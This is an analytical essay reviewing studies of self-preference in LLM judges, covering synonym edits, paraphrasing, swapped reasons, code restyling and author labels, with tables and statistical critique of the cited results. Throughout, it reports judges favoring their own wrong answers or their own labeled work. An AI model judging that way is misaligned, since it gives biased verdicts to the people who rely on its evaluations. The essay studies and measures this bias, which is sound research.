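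The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It appears to pool all five judges. If DeepSeek-V3 often recognizes and prefers its own answers, while Qwen2.5-7B rarely does either, the pooled correlation will be positive even if the two verdicts are unrelated within each judge. The answers also differ in content, since one gives the option the judge chose earlier and the other gives an option it rejected. A judge that can't tell the writing apart could still infer that it wrote the answer it agrees with. It would then name the same answer in reply to both questions, and the correlation would be high even if recognition didn't cause the preference.

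The edits should help here because they change the answer's style but not the chosen option. After two words were replaced with synonyms, recognition on the harmful cases fell, most clearly for the stronger judges. Accuracy on these cases rose (paired t-test, p < 0.01). Both changes are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

### Four more judges, with numbers

Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges, each comparing its own answers with those of the original five models. The recognition figures cover all of a judge's comparisons, while the accuracy figures cover only the harmful ones.

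| Judge | Accuracy, harmful cases | Change | Recognition, overall | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.78% → 33.52% | +6.74 | 8.28% → 7.11% | −1.17 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.84% → 32.18% | +3.34 | 66.99% → 65.89% | −1.10 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.28% → 31.43% | +3.15 | 76.23% → 72.94% | −3.29 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56% → 63.94% | +3.38 | 46.17% → 42.84% | −3.33 |

All four judges became more accurate and recognized their own answers less, but for two of them the drop in recognition is too small to fully explain the change in self-preference. Even if a judge changed its verdict every time it stopped recognizing an answer, Mistral-Small's 1.17-point fall in recognition could lower its self-preference by at most 1.17 points, and its self-preference fell by 6.74. Kimi-K2's self-preference changed three times as much as its recognition. For GPT-OSS and GLM, the two changes are about equal,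 so recognition could explain the change in self-preference only if almost every lost recognition flipped a verdict.

A more realistic estimate would use the correlation. If recognition and preference vary about equally, a correlation of 0.63 means preference should fall by about 0.63 points for each point that recognition falls, even if the whole correlation is causal. Self-preference should then fall by 0.7 points for Mistral-Small and Kimi-K2 and by 2.1 points for the other two. All the actual drops are larger.

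The explanation could still hold if recognition fell more on the harmful cases than overall. If it fell only on those cases, Kimi-K2's figures would fit as long as no more than a third of its comparisons were harmful. That's plausible, since DeepSeek-V3 had the worse answer in about a third of its own comparisons. For Mistral-Small, the share would have to be 17% or less, which seems low for a smaller model facing some strong rivals.

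The other possibility is that recognition weakened without changing the reply. A judge that gave a 90% probability to having written an answer before the edit and 60% afterward still names the same answer, but it may favor that answer less. This shift would appear in the probabilities of "1" and "2", which Panickssery and colleagues used for their scores in 2024, but not in the verdicts.

Mistral-Small's results are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. It recognized its own answer 8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Bai and colleagues found that models often score low on recognition because they rarely claim any text as their own, but that shouldn't matter when the judge has to claim one of two answers. If its replies were consistent, Mistral-Small could tell the answers apart quite well but attributed them to the wrong author. Yet it picked its own wrong answer as correct in 73%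 of the harmful cases. In many of those, it almost certainly favored an answer it attributed to the rival.

The quality heuristic that St. Amand and colleagues describe doesn't explain this either. A judge that followed it would have claimed as its own most of the wrong answers it preferred, and Mistral-Small didn't. Perhaps the 8% counts inconsistent replies as failures, in which case it may reflect order effects more than authorship.

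The direction of the change is also odd for a method that hides authorship. A judge that can no longer tell its own answer from the rival's should score around 50%. Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS moved slightly toward that figure, but Mistral-Small and GLM started below it and moved further away, attributing their own answers to the rival even more often. Attributing an answer to the rival could also make a judge less favorable to it, but then the edit would have caused more wrong attributions rather than hidden authorship.

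Because inconsistent verdicts are dropped, accuracy can also rise without any verdict switching to the right answer. For example, Mistral-Small might have given 100 consistent verdicts before the edit, 27 for the rival and 73 for itself. If 20 of the 73 then became inconsistent and were dropped, the rival would have 27 of the remaining 80, or 34%. A rise from 27% to 34% is roughly the one in the table. The edit would still have weakened the judge's preference for its own answer, but only by making some of its verdicts inconsistent.

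### Did the edit make the answer worse?

If the synonyms made the judge's reason clumsier or less accurate, the judge should favor it less, whoever wrote it. Mahbub and Feng compared the versions themselves and couldn't tell which was the original. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that changing two words can change the correct verdict on a text, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not. In the science fiction example, "attempts to plot a course" suggests failure a little more than "efforts" does, so it supports the claim that the crew calculated the route slightly less well.

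To check whether the synonyms had damaged the answer, Mahbub and Feng relied mainly on judges that had written neither answer. They gave these judges the same pairs, with and without the edit. If the synonyms had damaged the answer, these judges should have reacted about as strongly as the model that wrote it. Instead, all the judges reacted much more strongly when the edited answer was their own. OpenAI's o3, which the researchers used as a stand-in for human raters, also found little effect on quality.

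This makes it unlikely that damage to the answer alone explains the whole effect. But the comparison is weak because the author and the third-party judge aren't in the same position. In a harmful case, the author has by definition got the question wrong. A third-party judge may well know the right answer, and then swapping synonyms won't change its verdict. The author may be less sure of its verdict, and small edits change uncertain verdicts more easily, so it could react more strongly even without recognizing the answer as its own.

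A fairer comparison would use the proxy answers from Roytburg and colleagues, replacing two words in another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge's verdict changed as much as it does when its own answer is edited, recognition would explain little of the change.

Third-party judges may also keep their verdicts because they miss real changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdict on about 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't have mattered, but changed it on only 32% of the edits that should have. So a synonym may have changed something a careful reader would notice, even if the judge didn't react to it.

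Even a perfect third-party test couldn't separate recognition from familiarity. By the reasoning behind *DetectGPT*, an edit lowers the probability of a text more for the model that wrote it than for other models. A judge that only favors predictable text should therefore also react more strongly than a third party to edits to its own answer.

#### What the human comparisons can exclude

Mahbub and Feng also hired 30 annotators to compare the original and edited versions of 500 answers by five models. Five annotators looked at each pair, in random order and without knowing which version had been edited. Across the 2,500 judgments, the annotators showed no statistically significant preference for either version.

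How much this result rules out depends on how any damage would be spread across the answers. If all votes were independent, the standard error of the share preferring the original would be √(0.25/2,500), or 1 percentage point, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of about 53 to 47. But votes on the same pair are not fully independent. At the extreme, if all five annotators always agreed, there would be only 500 independent observations, and the study would have the same chance of detecting a preference of about 56 to 44. The result therefore rules out a general loss of quality that most readers notice.

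Rare damage is harder to rule out. Suppose that the synonyms spoil 5% of the answers, that every annotator notices, and that the votes on the other 95% split evenly. The original then wins 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 of the votes, or 52.5%, and the study would detect this only about two times in three. If the synonyms spoil 3% of the answers, the chance of detection is about 30%. These shares are similar in size to the changes in the table, where three of the four judges moved by a little over 3 points. Not every spoiled answer would flip a verdict, so damage could explain the whole change only if it fell mostly on answers where it did, but it could explain part of the change.

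The annotators may also have assessed something different from what the judges respond to. A synonym can read well but fit the passage slightly worse, and a reader would have to read several thousand words closely to notice.

#### Random changes of verdict

An edit can also raise accuracy on the harmful cases by flipping a few verdicts at random, without any loss of quality or recognition. A judge that chose its own answer in 73% of cases has far more verdicts that can flip toward the rival than away from it. If 5.5% of all verdicts flipped, about the rate Chen, Chen and colleagues found for harmless edits in a quite different task, Mistral-Small's accuracy would rise by 2.6 points, Kimi-K2's by 2.3 and GPT-OSS's by 2.4. The actual rises for Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS were only about a point larger.

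Asking in both orders should remove much of this noise, since an accidental flip would have to occur in both. Random flips also can't explain the result for GLM-4.5-Air. It already chose the rival in 61% of the harmful cases, so random flips would have lowered its accuracy by about a point, but its accuracy rose by more than 3 points. GLM is the best evidence among the four that the edit has a real effect in one direction.

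A simple control would be to replace two words in the *rival's* answer. If the original effect came from random flips in the judge's verdicts, this would again raise accuracy on the harmful cases for judges that mostly favor themselves. If it came from damage to the edited answer, accuracy would fall, because the edited answer would now be the right one. If it came from hiding the judge's own style, editing the rival's answer should have much less effect. Mahbub and Feng note that they haven't tested editing both answers at once, which would help with the quality objection in a similar way.

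### The same test on computer code

With code, it is easier to check that an edit preserves what matters. Mahbub and Feng used solutions to MBPP+, one of the sets of short programming problems that Chen, Wei and colleagues used in 2025. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B judged their own programs against those of six other models. In every case, the judge's program was wrong and the other model's was right.

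Another model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, rewrote the code in a different style, for example by turning step-by-step instructions into a more declarative form. It had to leave the comments unchanged. The researchers then ran both versions on all the test cases for the problem and discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output differed, so the rest fail in the same way as the originals.

The table gives each score before and after restyling, in percent.

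| Rival | Llama-3.1-70B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-70B: recognition | Llama-3.3-70B: accuracy | Llama-3.3-70B: recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 18.18 → 18.18 | 68.18 → 68.18 | 14.29 → 35.71 | 35.71 → 30.77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.71 → 35.29 | 42.86 → 32.35 | 22.73 → 54.55 | 13.64 → 14.29 |
| GPT-4o | 37.21 → 37.21 | 25.58 → 17.07 | 39.02 → 50.00 | 6.90 → 3.57 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 33.33 → 42.86 | 46.67 → 42.86 | 66.67 → 83.33 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
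| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 22.22 → 22.22 | 33.33 → 55.56 | 37.50 → 50.00 | 12.50 → 12.50 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 14.29 → 22.22 | 39.29 → 25.93 | 13.33 → 13.33 | 33.33 → 20.00 |

Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve combinations and fell in none, while recognition fell in seven. Mahbub and Feng conclude that restyling consistently reduces recognition and improves accuracy, but this describes the averages better than the individual combinations.

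The samples are tiny. A rise from 66.67% to 83.33% fits a judge going from four right answers out of six to five, and a rise from 14.29% to 35.71% fits one going from two out of 14 to five. If each sample is the smallest that fits its percentages, Llama-3.1-70B judged about 150 pairs in total and Llama-3.3-70B about 105. With the samples pooled at those sizes, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from about 26% to 31% and its recognition fell from 41% to 35%. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose much more, from about 30% to 46%, but its recognition fell only from about 17% to 13%.

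The rows also give no sign that accuracy improves most where recognition falls most. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy improved most against GPT-3.5 Turbo, by 32 points, but its recognition there rose slightly, probably because it recognized three programs both times, out of 22 and then out of 21. Against Llama 3.2 it never recognized its own code, before or after, and still became more accurate. Llama-3.1-70B's recognition against GPT-4o fell by a third, and its accuracy stayed exactly the same. With so few problems per row, though, some rows would depart from the pattern even if recognition were the whole cause.

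Most of the recognition scores are also well below 50%, as Mistral-Small's was. When its own program is wrong, Llama-3.3-70B usually says that it wrote the correct one, as St. Amand and colleagues' quality heuristic predicts. This suggests another explanation for the falls in recognition. The judge may find the error in its own program more easily after restyling. It would then prefer the rival's program more often and also claim more often to have written it, so self-preference and recognition would fall together.

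Identical outputs show that the rewritten program still has the same bug, but not that the bug is equally easy to see. A rewrite by a much larger coding model might well make it easier to see. Judges that wrote neither program could help test this, because a more visible bug should make them more accurate too.

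## Paraphrasing and rewriting answers into one style

Replacing two words leaves most of an answer's style in place. A full rewrite can make both answers read as if one model had written them, so the judge can no longer use style to identify its own. Two studies tried this and got opposite results. Mahbub and Feng had judges reword the competitor's answer, and the judges then chose their own wrong answers more often. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had an outside model rewrite both answers, and the judges favored their own answers less.

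### What a rewrite can remove

The effect depends partly on which model does the rewriting. If the judge rewords the competitor's answer, both texts end up close to the judge's style and should be about equally predictable to it. That would reduce the difference in familiarity that Wataoka and colleagues think causes self-preference. But the judge may weaken an argument it disagrees with. If the competitor rewords the judge's answer, the competitor may weaken the judge's argument instead, and the judge has to compare two texts in an unfamiliar style. An outside model wrote neither answer, but its style may be closer to one of them, for instance if it comes from the same model family as the judge.

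Rewriting only one answer makes the judge compare an edited text with an original, so its choice may depend on damage from the rewrite or signs of editing rather than on authorship. Rewriting both answers makes the comparison fairer. A plain target style may leave much of the original wording unchanged, while a conspicuous one, such as humor, hides more of it but adds jokes that could be better in one answer than in the other.

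None of these choices removes all signs of the original author. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell which of eight models had written an answer, a task where chance accuracy is 12.5%. The classifiers were right for 81.4% of the original answers and 71.9% of the answers after a language model had fully paraphrased them. Removing the paraphrases' first and last words, formatting, capitals and punctuation lowered accuracy to 55.9%. Some of the remaining signs are probably in the content, since models given the same prompt choose different points and examples, and a good paraphrase keeps them. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that meaning as well as wording distinguishes one model's text from another's.

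Removing the formatting alone does very little to make two models' answers more alike. In *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) took pairs of solutions in which two models had reached the same answer to the same math problem, and measured the distance between the two texts in a third model's internal representations. Removing the formatting reduced the average distance by 1.7%, and rewriting the solutions in plain prose reduced it by 8.2%.

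The rewriting model also adds its own stylistic traces. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories written by people, and measured 13 stylistic features before and after. Each feature moved in the same direction under all three models, with longer words, a more varied vocabulary, more commas and fewer contractions. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The average shift was 1.11 standard deviations. When the prompt told the models to preserve the author's voice, the shift was still 0.76, and 85% of the features moved in the same direction as before.

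Each model also had its own habits. Claude added about nine sentences per story, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer. A judge could in principle notice such habits in a text it had reworded. The effect is probably smaller when a language model wrote the original, because that text is already closer to the rewriter's style.

A model also leaves fainter traces when it rewrites a text than when it writes one. Modarres and colleagues could identify the model behind 84.7% of explanations, but only behind 35.9% of texts that models had produced by rewriting given material. So if a judge rewords a competitor's answer, the result probably keeps much of the competitor's style and picks up only a little of the judge's. However, style is harder to detect in short texts. Given only 50 words of the most heavily altered text, the classifiers were right 22% to 27% of the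 time. Mahbub and Feng asked for short reasons, like the 27-word one about the spaceship, so paraphrasing may have removed most of the stylistic evidence from them.

### When the judge rewords the competitor's answer

Mahbub and Feng tested judge paraphrasing on the same reading questions and five judges as in their main synonym test. The judge had to reword the competitor's reason while keeping its meaning, and its own answer stayed unchanged. Recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. If style reveals authorship and authorship drives preference, paraphrasing should have reduced both by more than replacing two words with synonyms did.

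Mahbub and Feng attribute this to what they call shared belief. They argue that a judge may prefer an answer because it sounds like the judge or because it argues for something the judge believes. Paraphrasing removes the difference in style, so the preference then depends mainly on belief. In a harmful case, the judge has already chosen the wrong option once, and its own answer is the one that argues for it.

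This explains why self-preference would survive the paraphrasing, but it doesn't as easily explain why it would increase. Suppose a judge's lean toward its own answer is b + s, where b comes from agreeing with the option and s from preferring its own way of writing. Equalizing the styles removes s, so the lean should shrink if s was positive. It can grow only if s was negative, meaning the judge preferred the competitor's style, or if b increased. Perhaps b increases because the judge pays more attention to content when the styles match, but the experiment doesn't test this.

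Damage to the edited answer could also explain the increase. Mahbub and Feng put synonyms into the judge's own answer but had the judge paraphrase the competitor's. If any edit makes an answer slightly less convincing, synonyms will reduce self-preference and judge paraphrasing will raise it, even if the judge can't recognize its own answer. Measured recognition would follow the same pattern if judges tend to claim the better answer as their own, as St. Amand and colleagues found. People and third-party judges gave Mahbub and Feng evidence that the synonyms did little damage. They report no such check for the paraphrases, where damage is more likely because the judge rewords the whole reason, which in the harmful cases is a correct argument for an option the judge rejected.

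The result also doesn't fit well with the view that judges simply favor familiar text. Rewording should make the competitor's answer more predictable to the judge, so the judge should favor it more. If rewording did have this effect, something else outweighed it.

### Swapping the reasons

To test whether style or belief matters more, Mahbub and Feng had each model write a reason for the option the other model had chosen. The judge then compared its own wrong option, supported by the competitor's reason, with the competitor's correct option, supported by the judge's reason. The judge should keep choosing the wrong option if it follows its belief, but switch to the correct one if it follows its own writing.

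The three stronger judges, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to choose the correct option. The two weaker ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, became less accurate. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the stronger judges recognize and prefer their own writing, even when it contradicts their earlier choice. They attribute the weaker judges' drop in accuracy to shared belief, in which the competitor's reason reinforces the judge's original mistake.

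But belief alone can't explain that drop in accuracy, because b is the same before and after the swap. The judge's lean toward the wrong option goes from b + s to b − s, a change of −2s. The weaker judges leaned further toward the wrong option after the swap, so s must have been negative for them, meaning they preferred the competitor's reasons to their own. That is plausible if stronger models wrote most of those reasons.

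Quality may also explain much of the stronger judges' result. They probably write better reasons than most of their competitors, so a third party might have switched to the correct option too. Among pairs in which both reasons came from the three stronger models, the switch was less pronounced but still there, which suggests that quality explains part of the effect. Accuracy could also have risen because both models now had to defend an option they hadn't chosen, which is easier for the model defending the correct option because the passage supports it. This would help any judge, although it clearly wasn't enough to raise the weaker ones' accuracy.

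DeepSeek-V3's results in the two experiments are easier to reconcile if it preferred its own reasons for their quality rather than their style, since rewording a weaker argument doesn't make it stronger. If it preferred its own style, making the competitor's answer sound like DeepSeek-V3 should have reduced its self-preference, but paraphrasing reversed the improvement from using synonyms. But if quality explains the preference, the swapped reasons are poor evidence that DeepSeek-V3 recognized its own writing.

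### Is agreeing with an answer a way of recognizing it?

Mahbub and Feng say recognition can happen at several levels of meaning, from word choice to opinions. This fits the 2024 definition by Panickssery and colleagues, which does not specify how a model recognizes its own text. Under that definition, a judge that identifies its answer by the opinion in it has recognized it.

The causal claim also requires that the judge favor the answer *because* it takes that answer to be its own. But, as in the synonym test, the judge's belief about which option is correct could produce both verdicts without recognition influencing preference. This explanation seems more natural, since the preference prompt includes nothing about authorship.

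The proxy answers used by Roytburg and colleagues can separate these two readings, because using another model's argument for the same wrong option changes the author but not the judge's belief. Three large judges still favored their own version in that comparison, so agreement doesn't fully explain those judges' preference. The same comparison could be run with judge paraphrasing. If paraphrasing the correct answer also made the judge choose a *proxy's* wrong answer more often, the increase would have little to do with who wrote the wrong answer.

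Recognition and preference moved together again, this time upward, but this doesn't clearly support the hypothesis that one causes the other. The intervention was supposed to lower recognition, so the researchers weren't controlling the variable they meant to change. The result mainly shows that the question "which of these did you write?" partly measures agreement. That question may also miss other forms of recognition. G. and Lindsey found that a model's explicit reports about authorship and its lower entropy on its own text depend on different internal pathways, so a judge could respond less to its own style and still name its own answer more often.

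Mahbub and Feng conclude that self-preference can't be eliminated, because a judge would have to stop relying on its own beliefs about what is correct. They suggest trying to keep judges from relying on those beliefs too heavily. That is a sensible goal, but the problem is then no longer about whether a judge recognizes its own writing. A judge that trusts its first answer too much will misjudge arguments against that answer no matter who wrote them, so hiding authorship won't help.

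### Rewriting both answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues worked mostly with open-ended instructions, which have no answer key. They measure self-preference by comparing a judge with outside judges. Their DBG score (for the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge) is

score = judge's win rate for its own answers − outside judges' win rate for the same answers.

If a judge picks its own answers 60% of the time and the outside judges pick them 52% of the time, the score is 8 points. The outside judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. As a check, the researchers had people compare 100 pairs of answers, and the outside judges' combined verdict matched the human verdict on 74 of them.

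The researchers justify the score with a model in which a judge chooses its own answer with probability σ(δ + b). Here δ is the answer's lead in quality, b is the judge's bias (not the belief term above), and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. They assume the outside judges have no bias, so the score estimates the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ). This difference depends on how evenly matched the answers are. With b = 0.5, it is 12.2 percentage points when the answers are equally good (δ = 0) but 4.3 when δ = 2.

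For the style transfer, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style. The researchers excluded it from the outside judges because it might favor text it had rewritten. The table shows the scores they quote, in percentage points. The combined column adds the two models' scores in each row.

| Models and new style | Larger model | Smaller model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
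| Llama-3.1 70B and 8B, attractive | 3.3 → 1.4 | 18.7 → 7.2 | 22.0 → 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B and 7B Instruct, humorous | 2.0 → 1.2 | 8.4 → 5.9 | 10.4 → 7.1 |

The combined score doesn't depend on the outside judges. If the two models in a row competed against each other, as they seem to have done, the outside judges' two win rates add up to 100%, whichever answers those judges prefer. The Llama figures support this. In the main experiment, which included DeepSeek-V3 as an outside judge, the two Llama models scored 0.4 and 21.6, which also add up to 22.0. So the drop to 8.6 can't come from the outside judges' preference for attractive prose.

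The four changes vary widely in size. The researchers used 500 instructions, so the 0.8-point drop for the larger Qwen model amounts to about four verdicts. The drop for Llama-3.1-8B amounts to more than 50, and it is the only one of the four changes that is clearly too large to be noise.

The fall in the score may still not be a drop in self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model without chat training, and it may be a poor judge. Suppose it can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks each side half the time. If the outside judges prefer its answers 31% of the time, its score is 19 points, although it has no bias toward itself. If DeepSeek-V3's rewriting then tidies up its clumsy answers and the outside judges' figure rises to 43%, the score falls to 7, even though the judge hasn't changed. The combined score would also fall, because the larger model would pick its rival's improved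 answers more often.

Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while Qwen2.5-14B scored only 2.1. A judge that guessed would score 41.7 if its answers deserved to win about 8% of the time, which is believable for a model as small as Qwen2.5-0.5B. Any increase in the outside judges' win rate for Llama-3.1-8B after the rewriting would show how much of the drop in its score came from better answers.

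Żatuchin cites this experiment to support the view that self-preference is small and "largely style-carried". The Llama pair fits that description if we take the scores at face value, since the combined score fell by 61%. For the Qwen pair it fell by only 32%, so most of the measured self-preference remained after the rewriting. Chen, Wang and colleagues are more cautious and suggest that the content of the answers may also contribute.

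They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations, and the pair's combined score fell from 12.6 to 3.2. Such training can make the models more alike in content and preferences as well as style. The rewriting test used a different pair of models, so the comparison is loose, but the result fits the idea that style is only part of the cause.

### Why the two studies disagree

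The most important difference is probably which answers the researchers changed. When the judge paraphrases only the competitor's answer, any loss of quality favors the judge's own. In the other study, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers, so any loss should affect them about equally.

The way each study measures self-preference makes this difference larger. Mahbub and Feng compare verdicts with an answer key. If paraphrasing spoils a correct argument, the key doesn't change, so a judge that rejects the argument counts as self-preferring. Chen, Wang and colleagues compare the judge with other judges that read the same rewritten texts. If rewriting makes an answer worse, the other judges should also rate it lower, so the damage mostly cancels out.

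The tasks also differ in how much the judge's beliefs can affect its choice. In the harmful cases, the judge's own answer and the competitor's always argue for different options, and the judge has already chosen the wrong one, so any effect of style competes with its belief about which option is correct. Two answers to an open-ended instruction may not contradict each other, so style can matter more. A judge that responds to both style and belief could therefore produce both results.

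It's harder to say how much depends on the rewriter. In judge paraphrasing, the judge rewords an argument it rejected. DeepSeek-V3 wrote neither of the answers it reworded, but it writes much better than some of the models that did, so it may have made their answers more equal in quality. Both studies may therefore have changed the quality of the answers as well as their style, in ways that made their results differ more.

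The missing experiment is to count the same harmful cases on QuALITY after an outside model rewrites both answers. If harmful self-preference fell, the increase after judge paraphrasing probably came from changing only the competitor's text. If it rose again, the idea that belief takes over would be much more plausible.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest so far. Judges chose between solutions to competition math problems, which have an answer key, and each judge had written some of the solutions. After Qwen3-8B rewrote all the solutions in plain prose, the judges chose the correct answer more often in eight of twelve settings, equally often in one, and less often in three. When Qwen3-8B judged its own rewrites, its accuracy changed by 0, +1.8 and −0.9 points in its three settings. So a judge can reword the answers without clearly becoming less accurate, at least when it rewords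 all of them. But these figures cover all of a judge's choices, so they don't show how often it chose its own wrong answer.

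## Hiding, showing or swapping the author's name

If recognition causes self-preference, a judge must first recognize from an answer's text that it wrote the answer, then rate the answer higher for that reason. Substituting synonyms or paraphrasing makes the answer harder to recognize. An author label supplies a name directly, so the judge doesn't have to infer the author from the text. Because the answer's wording stays the same, any change in the verdict must come from the label.

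Label experiments test whether a judge's belief about who wrote a text affects its preference. They can't show whether a judge forms such a belief without labels, and most judges work without them. A judge could favor any text labeled as its own and still be unable to recognize its own text without a label.

### Correct and swapped names in 2024

Panickssery and colleagues added the source's name in parentheses after each summary in their preference prompt. They ran the prompt once with the correct names and once with the two names swapped. The scores measure the judge's preference for the summary it actually wrote, so a judge that simply favors whichever summary is labeled as its own should score above 0.5 with correct names and below 0.5 with swapped ones.

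| Judge | XSUM: correct | XSUM: no names | XSUM: swapped | CNN/DailyMail: correct | CNN/DailyMail: no names | CNN/DailyMail: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.705 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.912 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.61 | 0.582 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.431 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 | 0.82 | 0.511 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.505 | 0.97 |

Swapping the names reversed GPT-4's preference on XSUM but barely changed it on CNN/DailyMail. Two averages separate the effect of the text from that of the name. The first is the mean of GPT-4's scores for its own text under the correct and swapped names, which balances out the effect of the names. On XSUM, this is (0.73 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.525. The second is the mean score for whichever summary carries GPT-4's name. With swapped names, that summary scores 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, so the mean on XSUM is (0.73 + 0.68) / 2 = 0.705. On CNN/DailyMail, the averages are 0.915 for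 the text and 0.525 for the name.

On XSUM, GPT-4 favored its own name but showed almost no preference for its own text (0.525). We would expect this if its preference for its own unlabeled summaries, also 0.705, came from identifying them as its own. If that preference had come from quality or familiarity, it should have stayed well above 0.525. But GPT-4 may also have used the names as a shortcut and relied less on the text.

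On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 favored its own text about as much with the names balanced out as it did without names. Either it preferred those summaries for reasons unrelated to authorship, or it didn't believe the swapped names. The second explanation is possible because GPT-4 recognized its own summaries better on CNN/DailyMail than on XSUM, but the researchers didn't ask the judges who they thought had written the labeled summaries. GPT-4's score on CNN/DailyMail was also near 1, which left less room for the names to change it, but this explains only part of the difference between the datasets. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretch the scale near 0 and 1, swapping the names still moved GPT-4's score by 1.75 on XSUM and 0.66 on CNN/DailyMail.

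GPT-3.5 shifted less than GPT-4 on XSUM, by 0.15, and about as little on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2's scores make little sense. Adding names raised its preference for its own summaries from about 0.5 to at least 0.82, whether the names were right or wrong, so a belief about authorship can't be the cause. Its mean scores after fine-tuning may also be unreliable, because they conflict with its verdict counts in the same paper.

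### A name also carries a reputation

A judge may favor the label "GPT-4" because GPT-4 is a strong model. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one blog post for each of ten titles. All three then picked the best post for each title when the posts had no names, true names or one of two sets of false names.

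Without names, each judge picked its own posts 45% to 50% of the time. Showing the true names raised Claude's rate of picking itself from 47% to 60%, but lowered Gemini's from 45% to 11%. When Claude's posts carried Gemini's name, Claude picked them only 18% of the time. When ChatGPT's posts carried Claude's name, Gemini picked them 61% of the time. Posts did better under Claude's name and worse under Gemini's, even when Gemini was the judge.

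The figures Saraf and colleagues give don't support their further claim that, under one set of false names, the judges consistently favored posts they believed to be their own. Gemini gave 51% of its votes to posts labeled as Claude's, and Claude gave 54% to posts labeled as ChatGPT's. In both cases, these were the judge's own posts under a rival's name. With only ten titles, the exact percentages mean little, but the drop for Gemini is hard to reconcile with a general preference for one's own name.

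### Labels without names

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the effect of model reputations by calling each item either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". They also removed differences in writing style by having the judges rate selections from a fixed list of 200 story elements, such as one-sentence descriptions of an event or a character. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 elements, and the same ten served as judges. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3 and two Qwen3.6 models.

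The selections still contained clues about which model had made them. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the other 299 identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

#### The blind ratings

Each judge first rated all 300 selections three times without labels, on a scale from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, tellability (whether the story has a point worth telling) and dimensionality (whether the elements depend on each other). Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. The gap was significant for Kimi (+1.09), GPT-5.5 (+0.86) and Claude (+0.51). Grok (−0.67) and the smaller Qwen (−0.90) scored their own selections significantly lower. Nearly all the judges rated Kimi's selections highly, so Kimi's high scores for its own selections may have been correct.

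To control for this, Chae and colleagues fitted the model

score = β₀ + β · (1 if the selection is the judge's own) + judge + selector + selection.

The last three terms adjust for how severe each judge is, how good each model's selections are, and how good the particular selection is, so β measures self-preference. With all ten judges, β was small but significant, at 0.18 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23). It fell to 0.003 when the researchers left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores in every category.

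These two judges matter this much even though their raw gaps were only +0.04 and −0.08. A judge that gives nearly everything a 6 also gives a 6 to its own weak selections, and if the other judges rate those selections lower, the model counts the difference as self-preference.

The researchers also kept all ten judges and allowed the size of the self-preference to differ between them. The estimate was still 0.18, but the interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44. The abstract's claim that self-preference "disappears" is a little too strong, because the data are consistent with either no average self-preference or a moderate one. The judges differed a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so some probably favor their own selections and others mark them down.

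Chae and colleagues think the judges couldn't recognize their own selections, which would explain the lack of a clear preference, but they didn't ask the judges whether they could. They also treat the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. This seems like a weak test to me, because familiarity, in the sense of low perplexity, depends mostly on wording, and the wording was the same for every model.

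#### The labeled ratings

For the label test, the researchers matched 40 pairs of selections per judge, each with one by the judge and one by another model. The judge's blind ratings of the two had to be within 0.25 points overall and within 1 point in each category. The judge then rated every selection alone, three times under each label, for 4,800 ratings in total. These are the average scores:

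| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 (true label) | 4.50 (false label) |
| Another model | 4.91 (false label) | 4.48 (true label) |

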